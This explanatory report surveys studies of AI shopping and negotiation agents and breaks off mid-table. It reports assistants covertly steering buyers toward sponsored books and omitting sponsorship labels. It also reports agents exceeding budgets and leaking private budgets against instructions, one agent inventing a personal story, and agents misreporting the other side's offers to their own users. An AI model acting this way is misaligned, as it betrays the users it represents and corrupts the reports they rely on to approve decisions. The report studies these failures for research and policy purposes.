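A user who reads the agent's advice before buying could in principle detect the bias and ignore it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this in two preregistered experiments with 2,012 frequent e-book readers. Each participant browsed a catalog of real Kindle titles and chose one to keep. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

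Some participants used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked to an assistant that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2. Afterward, participants said whether the system had pushed any products and, if so, which ones. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed nothing scored zero.

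| How the store promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

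Putting sponsored books first had little effect on these readers, although position strongly affected the agents in the mock store. The conversation did change people's choices. When the assistant tried to persuade them, only 22% reported any bias, but those who did usually identified the sponsored books correctly. The assistant persuaded fewer people when it had to be subtle, but it still did much better than either method that relied on placement alone.

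The warning and labels didn't significantly reduce the share of participants who chose a sponsored book. Participants knew the assistant would promote certain titles, could see which ones, and mostly took its advice anyway. Some may have reasoned that a sponsored book can still be a good one, which was true here because the sponsorships were assigned at random.

In the bookstore experiment, the five models didn't differ significantly in how well they persuaded, but in the flight experiment Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast behaved very differently. The instructions may explain why models differed more in the flight experiment. The booking site only suggested a preference and left the models room to decline, while the bookstore directly told them to persuade. A model that resists an operator's suggestion may still follow a direct instruction.

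To find out whether persuasion left people worse off, Salvi and colleagues offered each participant $1 in exchange for the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in each group that had faced persuasion, 3 points in the group whose assistant only listed sponsored books first, and 1 point in the search group, where the change was not significant. If about 35% kept the book at first, a 5-point fall means roughly one in seven of them changed their minds.

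This is weak evidence that persuasion is harmless. The offer tests whether people prefer the chosen book to a dollar, not whether they prefer it to the book they would otherwise have picked. Someone might value the promoted novel at $3 and keep it, even though they would have valued another at $6. The books were also free to participants, and the sponsored ones were on average as good as the rest. An equally persuasive sponsor that charged twice as much would do more harm.

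### Steering through the questions

An agent can also favor a sponsor through the questions it asks before it recommends anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, isolates this effect by using one model to ask the question and another to pick the product. The second model receives the products, the question and the user's answer, but no information that there is a sponsor.

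In one example, headphones A cost $103 and headphones B cost $114, both well within the budget. They have the same battery life, but B is far more comfortable and A is far better on a third feature, perhaps sound quality. The agent asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?"

Suppose one user gives sound a weight of 0.68, comfort 0.22 and battery life 0.10, and another swaps the weights for sound and comfort. Both honestly answer "wearing comfort", so a selection program that has only this answer chooses B for both. Li scores each product by multiplying its ratings by the user's weights and subtracting a small penalty for a higher price. B is the right choice for the user who cares most about comfort, who gets 0.80 from it and would have got 0.53 from A. The user who cares most about sound gets 0.52 from B and would have got 0.76 from A.

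The two conversations are identical, so nobody reading them could tell which user received the worse product. The selection program made a reasonable inference from the information it had. If B's maker paid to have the question asked, the bias entered before the program made its choice.

In 40 cases with simulated users, Li tested whether selective questions could lead a model to choose a sponsored product. GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions. When they were neutral, the model chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When Li told GPT-6 Sol to ask about that product's strength and leave out its competitor's, the figure rose to 70%. The change made the outcome worse for the user in 12 cases and better in none. A mild instruction, which mentioned that the platform would benefit from one product but asked GPT-6 Sol to stay helpful, changed no choices. So selective questions can change which product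 a model chooses, but the study gives no evidence that models start asking them just because they learn of a sponsor.

The products and users were invented, and every case followed the same simple pattern, so the 30-point effect isn't an estimate for real shops. The results are more informative about audits. When Li had another model judge 20 of the one-sided conversations, that model found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, including five that were clearly worse for the user. It detected the problem only when asked whether the question had covered the important trade-off.

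### Advertising in deployed agents

The experiments show what models do when an operator asks them to sell, but how often real operators ask is harder to establish. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. An audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, separate from the generated text. The bookstore assistant, by contrast, worked its promotion into the conversation.

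For other products, outsiders know much less. In May 2026 Amazon combined several features into "Alexa for Shopping", an agent that recommends and buys products using a customer's shopping history. *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), observes that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether Amazon's advertising relationships influence its choices.

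Ads can also reach an agent from outside. To look up prices or hotels, an agent often calls a tool on another company's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The model reads the server's reply, which may contain ads. In November 2026 Pouryousef and colleagues contacted every public MCP server they could find. Of the 101,363 that responded and listed their tools, 579 (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising, and 226 of those returned ads in response to test queries.

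Such ads are therefore still rare, at least among servers that don't require a login, which are the only ones counted. The count gives an unused server the same weight as a popular one, so it doesn't show how often agents encounter ads.

The ads that did appear were poorly labeled. Pouryousef and colleagues looked for five kinds of information that US and EU rules or guidance call for:

- a label marking the item as sponsored
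- the advertiser's name
- the reason for showing the ad
- the commercial relationship behind it
- a clear separation from ordinary results

Only 9.3% of the ads had an explicit sponsored label, and 42% provided none of the five. About 65% of the links hid their destination, so an agent would have to open the link to learn what it was recommending.

The ads also changed with what the user seemed to want. Asking the same question again produced almost the same ads. When the researchers kept the topic but changed the purpose of the request, for example by asking to buy the item online, the overlap between the two sets of ads fell by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each tool labeled its ads the same way however commercial the question was.

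A web page shows the user an ad next to its label, but an agent's user sees them only if the model passes them on. In the flight experiment, most models left out the sponsorship more often than they mentioned it. Sellers also have a reason to omit the label, since the agents in the mock store avoided sponsored listings. Most of the ads on MCP servers were affiliate links, which pay the server's owner a commission on sales. Such a link may lead to a result that would have appeared anyway, so a missing label doesn't always mean that someone paid for the ranking.

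Pouryousef and colleagues found 173 advertising networks aimed at agents, but server operators had inserted at least 54% of the ads themselves. This makes the labels harder to fix than if a few networks supplied most of the ads. They therefore propose adding a standard field to MCP that marks each paid item and gives the advertiser, the reason for the ad and the link's destination. The user's software could then display this information whatever the model wrote. The proposal still relies on operators to declare their ads, though software could check the declarations against known affiliate links.

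### A legal duty of loyalty

Labels would leave the decision to the user, and they did little for the readers in the bookstore. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue more generally against relying on disclosure, because it works only if people have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. A person who delegates a purchase may never see the options the agent rejected, and may not look at the transaction until it is complete.

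One proposal is that the law treat companies that develop or deploy consumer agents as fiduciaries, as it already treats lawyers. A fiduciary must be loyal, acting in the other person's best interests without pursuing hidden gains. The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personality and no money to pay damages. It would cover only what the user has delegated, and would apply first in sectors such as health care and finance.

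The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees. They could not steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

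Existing law probably doesn't impose this duty, so Congress or a regulator would have to. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that courts recognize an agency relationship only where the principal directly controls the agent's actions, and users don't directly control the companies behind their AI agents. A draft bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would have providers register with the FTC and would prohibit agents from benefiting the provider to the user's detriment. Its future is uncertain. Sally Hubbard, in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, would accept a weaker rule, under which an agent may work for a company as long as users understand that it does.

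*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues against "single-minded loyalty" to users and for agents that promote a wider range of interests and values. It adds that companies that invest heavily in agents may expect those agents to serve the companies' commercial interests to some degree. Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that doctors and financial firms already balance duties to patients and clients against duties to shareholders, and that the law sometimes puts the client first. This answers the commercial objection fairly well. It does less to address harm to people outside the transaction, though *AI Agents and the Law* makes an exception to loyalty for actions that break the law.

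A more difficult objection is that nobody can specify what loyalty requires of an AI agent. Companies don't fully understand why their models choose as they do. When an agent buys the more expensive of two similar staplers, the cause may be a commission, the stapler's position at the top of the page, or a bias toward the brand that nobody intended. If a court can't tell these causes apart, a company could face liability for ordinary errors, or escape it by describing every favor to a sponsor as an error. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* anticipates this objection and argues that if companies can't ensure their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them.

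That reply goes too far. By the same standard, we would have to withdraw an agent that sometimes favors the top row for no good reason, even if it saves its users money overall. The example of Alice's $5 fee showed that an imperfect delegate can still be worth having.

A better reply is that a duty of loyalty doesn't require perfect choices. A lawyer who gives honest but mistaken advice may be negligent but isn't disloyal. Most of the four obligations concern things a company controls and can document, such as who pays it, what its standing instructions contain and how it uses data. An undisclosed referral fee would breach the first obligation whether or not anyone could explain the model's choice.

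The ban on steering is harder to apply, because it depends on what the agent does. Genasci Smith and colleagues admit that users can't see such breaches and would usually lose too little to sue, so private lawsuits won't be enough. But a regulator could detect steering without explaining any single purchase. It could assign the sponsorship at random, as Wu and colleagues did with airlines, and check whether the recommendations change with it. If they do, the sponsorship is the cause, rather than the page or the brand. The test would require access to the operator's system, and it would have to cover the questions the agent asks as well as the products it recommends.

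## In a negotiation, what counts more, the user's instructions or the model?

An agent with no sponsor can still get its user a poor deal. When the buyer and seller of an old bicycle both use agents, the price depends on how well each agent bargains. The seller can try to get a better price by telling the agent, for example, to start high or be friendly. But some models may be better negotiators than others, whatever their users tell them. Two experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether the instructions or the model matters more.

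### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 among employees in its San Francisco office. Claude interviewed each of the 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each person's answers became the standing instructions for their agent, which had $100 to spend.

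The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging platform, in ordinary language and without a fixed bargaining procedure. The volunteers couldn't step in or approve a deal. (A user's presence can itself change how an agent negotiates, according to *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026).)

Four copies of the market ran at the same time, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the volunteers later exchanged the goods in person. The volunteers didn't find out which market was real until they had completed a survey.

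A volunteer could have Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, which let Anthropic compare the models with the same person and instructions. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For 44 items, an Opus agent made the sale in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average. In a broader estimate, which uses all 782 deals from the four markets and accounts for the models on both sides, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. Each of these last two differences is about an eighth of the average price, $20.05.

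The price gap on a single item could be much larger. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same one for $35. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 in one market and $38 in another.

Some of the other figures are weaker evidence. Items were about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with Opus, but this difference falls just short of statistical significance. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but those averages cover different items, so the $2.45 estimate is a better guide to how much more a buyer pays with a weaker agent. Even that estimate could overstate the effect of haggling, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities, as Anthropic acknowledges.

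### Did the volunteers notice?

In the survey, volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction on a seven-point scale was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, but the difference was not significant.

The volunteers also saw their results from the four markets side by side and ranked them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. At least 20 would have had to favor Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the test could only have detected a strong preference. People may also have ranked the markets by which goods they ended up with, and a few dollars would hardly affect that.

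The fairness ratings are more informative. Both $38 and $65 look like reasonable prices for a broken bike. Outside an experiment, people see only one of these prices, so they have little reason to suspect that a different agent would have got the other.

### Aggressive instructions

One volunteer told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to come across as nice, because the other traders were coworkers. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and mark which volunteers had asked for aggressive bargaining.

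Items from aggressive sellers sold for roughly $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Anthropic therefore measured how much of the gap between the asking price and the seller's minimum each agent had captured. By that measure, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that was also not significant.

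The agents did respond to instructions about style. One volunteer, Rowan, asked the agent to talk like "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", and it did so throughout its listings, its offers and a tearful purchase of the folding bike.

Anthropic concludes that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that Opus outperformed Haiku. Each person's instructions were the same in all four markets, so Anthropic could estimate the effect of aggressive instructions only by comparing different people, who were trading different things, which makes the estimates imprecise. Based on the reported figures, the plausible effect of aggressive buying is anywhere from about $3.30 saved to $4.50 lost, a range that includes the $2.45 saved by having Opus. The estimated effects on the chance of selling an item are nearly the same,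 5 percentage points for aggressive instructions and 7 for Opus, and neither is statistically significant.

The asking price is also an instruction. Controlling for it is the right way to isolate the effect of tone, but this leaves out the instruction most likely to affect the final price. The experiment can't show how much a higher asking price helped, because people probably ask more for better goods, and no seller asked different prices for the same item in different markets.

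### One model, hundreds of authors

In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra took the opposite approach. They kept the goods and the goal the same and varied who wrote the instructions. Participants wrote instructions for agents negotiating over a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles. If the agents didn't agree, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would buy one from a dealer for $22,000. Any price in between left both sides better off, with $4,000 to divide. At $19,500, for example, the seller gains $1,500 and the buyer $2,500.

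Each participant saw examples of good and bad "strategic playbooks", then wrote one for buying and one for selling. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting. Their bonus was the average amount their two agents gained, divided by 1,000, so a person whose agents took half of the $4,000 in both roles earned $2. Everyone had the same goal, and differences in taste or attitude to risk were not supposed to affect the results.

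eLLMo's summary, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, reports that 299 participants wrote instructions for agents and 304 in a comparison group bargained with each other directly. All the agents used the same model, and the researchers paired buying and selling agents in a round-robin tournament. eLLMo sells simulated shoppers, so it has an interest in showing that instructions matter.

About 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the money depended on who had written their instructions. The researchers estimated how well each writer's agents did on average, then calculated how much of the spread these averages accounted for. The remaining variation includes chance, since a model can reach different deals from identical instructions. Numerical summaries of the instructions' text accounted for 63% of the variation, and the writers' measured traits, such as demographics, personality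 and negotiating experience, for about 17%. These percentages overlap, so they can't be added together.

Although the agents shared a model, the variance of their outcomes was 16.5% higher than in the comparison group, which corresponds to a spread about 8% wider. Around 35% of the deals between people split the money equally, compared with 14% of the deals between agents. Women did worse than men when selling in person, but their selling agents did better than the men's, even though the agents had no information about who had written their instructions.

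Measured traits explain only a small part of the differences between the people who write the instructions. Imas and colleagues call what remains "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it serves one's goal. That name may overemphasize the machine. Someone who knows when to hold out for a better price could get the same result by writing a better playbook, without knowing anything about language models.

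### How far do the two studies conflict?

Anthropic calls its result "somewhat in tension" with *Agentic Interactions*. Much of the tension comes from how the studies divide up the variation. *Agentic Interactions* used one model for everyone, so differences between models could not account for any of the 73%. Project Deal's estimate of two extra deals comes from comparing each volunteer with themselves in another market, which removes every difference between people, including their instructions. The model and the instructions can therefore each matter a great deal when the other is held fixed.

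Comparing the effects of the instructions and the model requires an experiment that varies both. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) did this in a later book-trading market and found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

Who wrote the instructions may explain why tone had no clear effect in one study when the text of the instructions accounted for 63% of the variation in the other. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed the volunteers for their agents' instructions, so a clumsy negotiator may have ended up with instructions as clear as anyone else's. The car buyers and sellers wrote their own. This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study varied who did the writing. Researchers could have Claude interview the car participants and write their playbooks, then check whether the 73% falls.

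The content of the instructions also differed. "Negotiate hard" describes an attitude, while a playbook can specify the first offer, the size of each concession and the point at which to walk away. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes from a talk by Imas, reports that bad instructions set strict boundaries such as a maximum price, while good ones described a strategy and overall goals. The data from the car experiment could test this explanation, because the researchers have every playbook and could code its price limits, planned offers and tone separately. The 63% figure combines them.

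Other studies of tone have found different results. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) studied negotiations in which some agents requested something that others held. Rewriting the request changed the text of the negotiation but not the outcome. The identity of the agent holding the item explained about half the variation in what was handed over, while the identity of the requesting agent explained about 2%.

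In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), sellers with a "competitive" persona got an average price of 55.96 and won 65% of their games, while "cooperative" sellers got 43.88 and won 16%. Competitive buyers also did well. But MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that warmer agents got better outcomes in an international competition.

These results may be compatible if an instruction about style matters only when it changes the offers. A competitive persona probably affects which deals an agent accepts as well as how it talks. A cowboy accent affects only how it talks, and a more moving appeal doesn't change the offers of an agent that has already decided what to give away. Warmth could help in another way, by keeping the other side talking until there is a deal.

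The remaining explanation is that the studies compared models in different ways. Project Deal put Anthropic's strongest model against its smallest. Imas and colleagues report that better models made "not much of a difference" to the car negotiations, which would contradict Project Deal if only one side had the better model. If both sides had it, their advantages would largely cancel out, as a third study shows.

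### Comparing agents with ideal bargainers

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop sells it for $60. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the shop knows whether demand is high, about 80 units, or low, about 40.

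The quantity determines how much money there is to share, and the payment determines how the two sides divide it. When demand is high, the best order is 80 units. The shop can expect to sell about 76 of them for about $4,560, because demand sometimes falls short. The units cost $2,400 to make, which leaves $2,160. A payment of $3,480 divides that equally. If the shop orders only 60 units, about $1,795 is left, so the two sides have about $365 less to share.

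The benchmark is the game's equilibrium, which is how two perfectly rational bargainers would play if each drew the right conclusions from the other's offers. They would agree in 1.25 rounds on average and lose almost none of the available profit. Liang and Xu therefore have a standard for how well an agent could have done, which Project Deal lacked.

The strongest models captured 98.9% of the available profit, the middle tier 96.4% and the weakest 91.0%. The models took about three rounds on average, much longer than the ideal bargainers, and the strongest models took longest. In the main version of the game, profit loses value with every round, so this delay reduced the average to 66%. Liang and Xu treat that figure as a stress test, because a round between agents takes seconds and would rarely cost a real company so much.

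How the agents divided the profit depended on both models. The table shows the buyer's share when two OpenAI models bargained with themselves and with each other.

| | GPT-5 mini buying | GPT-5.2 buying |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini selling | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 selling | 35.2% | 37.9% |

A buyer that switches from GPT-5 mini to the stronger GPT-5.2 gains about 10 points if the seller keeps GPT-5 mini. If both sides switch, the buyer ends up 4 points worse off than before. An experiment that replaced everyone's model would therefore find a fairly small change, even though upgrading only one side would have a large effect. This fits both Project Deal and the car negotiation result.

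However, a stronger model does not win against every opponent. When the top models of the three companies negotiated with each other, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro did best, keeping 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller. Project Deal compared two models from the same company, so users can't conclude from its result that the most capable model on the market will get them the best price.

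Liang and Xu also varied the patience given in the agent's instructions, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a profit is worth if the deal comes a round later. At 0.4, a profit of $1,000 agreed in the second round counts as $400. An impatient agent loses more by holding out, so it should concede more. When the seller was patient and the buyer was not, ideal bargainers would have given the buyer about 13% of the profit, and the models gave 40%. When the buyer was the patient one, ideal bargainers would have given the buyer 91%, and the models gave 71%. The models responded to patience in the right direction but stayed closer to an equal split.

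Patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share and the model's tier for 8%, but these figures don't show that instructions count far more than the model. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 15% of the total variation. The company behind the model was not one of them, although average buyer shares ranged from 40% for OpenAI's models to 70% for Alibaba's when each model bargained with itself. Each agent's patience was also a number that both agents knew and that changed what a late deal was worth. A user who writes "take your time" doesn't change what the other side knows or what the deal is worth.

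When Liang and Xu removed all conversation and let the agents exchange only numbers, the differences between companies persisted, and five of the nine models showed no detectable change in how they divided the profit. Most of the difference between these agents therefore comes from their offers rather than their tone.

### A worse price, or the wrong goal

All three studies measure an agent's performance mostly by how much money it gets. This reflects bargaining skill, meaning how good the terms are that an agent can get for a fixed goal. Fidelity to what the user wants is a separate quality, and an agent can have one without the other.

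Mark, the volunteer who wanted to seem nice to coworkers, told Claude that he saw the market as a chance to help other people explore hobbies, and that he wanted to "facilitate trade". If his agent had pressed a colleague into paying $3 more, that would count as a success in the price data, but it might have embarrassed Mark. A friendly tone was part of his goal, so the finding that tone didn't affect prices is weak evidence about whether his agent served him well.

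One volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had correctly guessed his taste and may have got a good price, but he didn't need a second one. Another agent, while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved into a new place. The user and the colleague both went on the outing, but the user had not asked the agent to make anything up.

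Project Deal measured this kind of failure only through anecdotes and the survey. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would have paid for such a service. Their satisfaction is some evidence that the agents represented them faithfully, though they were Anthropic employees who had volunteered and been given $100 to spend.

*Agentic Interactions* could not measure a mismatch in what people wanted, because it gave everyone the same goal. Imas and colleagues do warn of a "specification hazard", in which incomplete instructions leave the agent following some objective that the user can't inspect. For example, a seller's agent told to "get the best deal possible" might take this as a request to avoid conflict. The final price wouldn't show whether the agent had misread the goal or had understood it and bargained badly.

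Liang and Xu come closer to measuring both. They instructed every agent to reject contracts that would lose money. The weakest tier accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest models when they bargained with themselves. Almost all of these cases came from two older models that don't reason before answering, and GPT-4o mini alone had a rate of 36.2%. In most cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The agent broke a clear instruction, but probably because it miscalculated rather than because it had a different aim.

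Consumer agents have also broken limits that required no calculation to follow. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to $900. It also reports that buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more in retail negotiations than they would have with an equally capable agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that model size affects negotiating ability, a finding Anthropic cites as similar to its own.

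*Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a study in which agents bought phones for substantially more than the user's maximum in 10% of cases, and in nearly 20% when the user had set a mid-range budget. The agents also routinely revealed the user's private budget to the seller after being told not to. The two failures are connected, because a seller who knows what a buyer can afford has less reason to offer a discount.

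In tests by Shimizu and colleagues, agents that judged one product at a time almost never exceeded a price limit. A limit may be harder to keep over several rounds of haggling, when the seller keeps giving reasons to pay a little more, although the studies also used different models.

| Study | Worse terms for the user | Something the user did not want |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Prices and number of deals with each model | Survey answers and anecdotes only |
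| Imas and colleagues | Share of the $4,000 | Not measured, as everyone had the same goal |
| Liang and Xu | Share of the profit, compared with ideal bargainers | Loss-making contracts accepted against instructions |
| Stanford HAI | About 2% more paid with a weaker agent | An example of a purchase far over budget |

For the weaker models, Liang and Xu recommend software that checks every contract for a loss before the agent can accept it. Similar software could enforce a user's budget, since that is also a number. But these checks don't prevent poor bargaining. If the owner of the folding bike had set a minimum of $35, the software would have approved both the $38 sale and the $65 sale.

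## Does keeping the user involved make the agent more faithful?

The volunteers in Project Deal couldn't approve or stop a deal, and they didn't notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices. Other arrangements give the user a part in the decision. For the running shoes, an advisor agent would propose a pair and let the user accept, change or reject it. A coach would comment only after the user had picked a pair. An agent that asks for confirmation does the shopping itself and stops just before paying. The user can also set a standing rule, such as "never buy anything I can't return", which settles one question for many purchases. An agent can also ask questions along the way, such as whether the user runs on roads or trails.

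Early questions, requests for confirmation and standing rules give the user different chances to correct the agent. The answer to an early question can change the whole search. A request for confirmation comes at the end and usually concerns one product, so the user would have to search again to learn what else was available. A standing rule takes no time during a purchase, but the user has to foresee the cases it will cover.

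### An advisor, a coach or a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (February 2026) compared three forms of help in a trading game, which 243 people played in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colors, and each color was worth a different amount to each player. On each of nine turns, one player offered a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. A good trade left both sides better off, and players earned a bonus based on how much the value of their chips rose.

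Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The advisor suggested a move, the coach commented on the player's draft, and the delegate made the move itself, which the player couldn't veto. Players could ignore the help on any turn. Zhu and colleagues scored each group by the percentage of the largest possible gain it achieved. Groups without AI had averaged 53.7% in an earlier study.

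| Form of help | Change in the group's score | Players who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |
| None | | 21% |

Only the delegate's gain is statistically significant (p = 0.033), and even that gain is uncertain because it is not significant after a correction for testing three forms of help (p = 0.10).

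The same model provided all three kinds of help, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the offers they asked the advisor to draft, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. After hearing from the coach, they revised their own offer 30.5% of the time but reversed a decision to accept or decline only 4% of the time.

The data on individual trades support this explanation only in part. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help created nearly as much value as the delegate's (3.20 against 3.29 per trade), and there were almost as many of them. The gap was larger for offers people made without help, which created 2.68 in the advisor games and 3.11 in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's bolder offers improved everyone's trading, but they also think skilled players may have chosen to play by hand. Time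 pressure may also have mattered, because players had 60 seconds to make an offer and the model took about 10 of them to respond, leaving less time to consider advice.

### Is the wish for control a mistake?

Zhu and colleagues think the preference for the advisor is best explained by algorithm aversion, people's tendency to reject a program's help unless they can change its output, even when their changes make things worse. One player liked the advisor because "I still have full control". But they also take seriously that people may value making their own decisions. Small trades of equal value can build trust among people who will deal with each other again, and someone accountable for a decision at work has good reason to check it.

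The game provides little evidence that the players were wrong. The instructions deliberately left out that the agent traded better than people, so players didn't know the main reason to delegate. The stakes were also low. Having the delegate available instead of the advisor was worth about 60 cents to a player, by a rough calculation from the average bonus of $4.50. In the delegate games, people who never used the delegate for an offer gained slightly more than people who did. If the delegate helped the whole group, a player could benefit without delegating.

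The game also removed the best reason to stay involved, because the researchers assigned the value of every chip and players had no tastes of their own to add. When an agent buys shoes, the user's change to its suggestion may be the first sign that it misjudged them. An edit that would lower the score in the chip game could therefore make a real purchase more faithful. Some people also enjoy choosing their own shoes, and they would lose that even if an agent picked the same pair. Preferring the advisor is a mistake only for someone who wants the best result and wrongly believes the advisor will deliver it.

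User involvement doesn't always improve the result, however. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment. The agent drafted a plan and then carried it out step by step. User involvement could repair flawed plans and fix errors in their execution, but it sometimes made a plan worse. It also took considerable mental effort and lowered people's confidence in their decisions. It didn't teach them when to trust the agent, possibly because the wrong plans looked plausible.

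### How agents change when the user is present

The user's involvement can also change how the agent behaves. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (October 2026) reports 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The seven games ranged from selling a bicycle to dividing camping supplies. In one version, the agent negotiated alone from a written description of what its user wanted. In the matched version, it could consult a simulated user, who also had to consent to the final deal. The user couldn't see the messages between the two agents.

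The user's presence helped the agents get better deals, with payouts 13.7% higher on average. The gain was largest in simple haggling over a price and close to zero in the two games where the parties divided several kinds of goods.

Second, the agents bargained harder. They made smaller concessions in six of the seven games and opened with more extreme offers in some games. They also presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand in 17.35% of negotiations, up from 2.92%. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable".

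Third, the agents misbehaved more often. The share of agents that misled or improperly pressured the other side, or brought in terms outside the negotiation, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. In 14.3% of negotiations, the agent did something similar to its own user, most often by misreporting what the other side had offered or said. One agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller wouldn't lower the price, although the seller had never said so.

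The researchers then limited what the user contributed. A passive user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". Another kind took part in the first conversation and was passive after that.

| | No user | Passive user | User active only at the start | Active user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payout compared with no user | | −0.3% | +7.0% | +13.7% |
| Misconduct toward the other side | 2.6% | 3.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
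| Misconduct toward the agent's own user | | 8.6% | 8.8% | 14.3% |

Agents got better deals because of what the user said, but much of their misconduct appeared even when the user said nothing useful. The misconduct didn't improve the deals, since it had almost no correlation with an agent's payout.

Real users may gain less than 13.7%, because GPT-5.6 Terra played the user in every game and the agents were in effect getting advice from a second capable model. The gain was 19.0% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9.6% when Terra advised another copy of itself. Misconduct also varied by agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its own user in half of the negotiations, compared with 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

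False reports matter for any arrangement that relies on the user's approval. A user who consents to a deal because of a false report hasn't really judged the deal, even though their agreement is on record.

### Approving each action or setting rules

Approval can also fail when the agent describes its actions accurately. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

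One group had to approve every action. A second group had to approve only the actions that a model, Claude Sonnet 5, had flagged, which included all seven unnecessary ones. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Approve flagged actions | Set standing rules |
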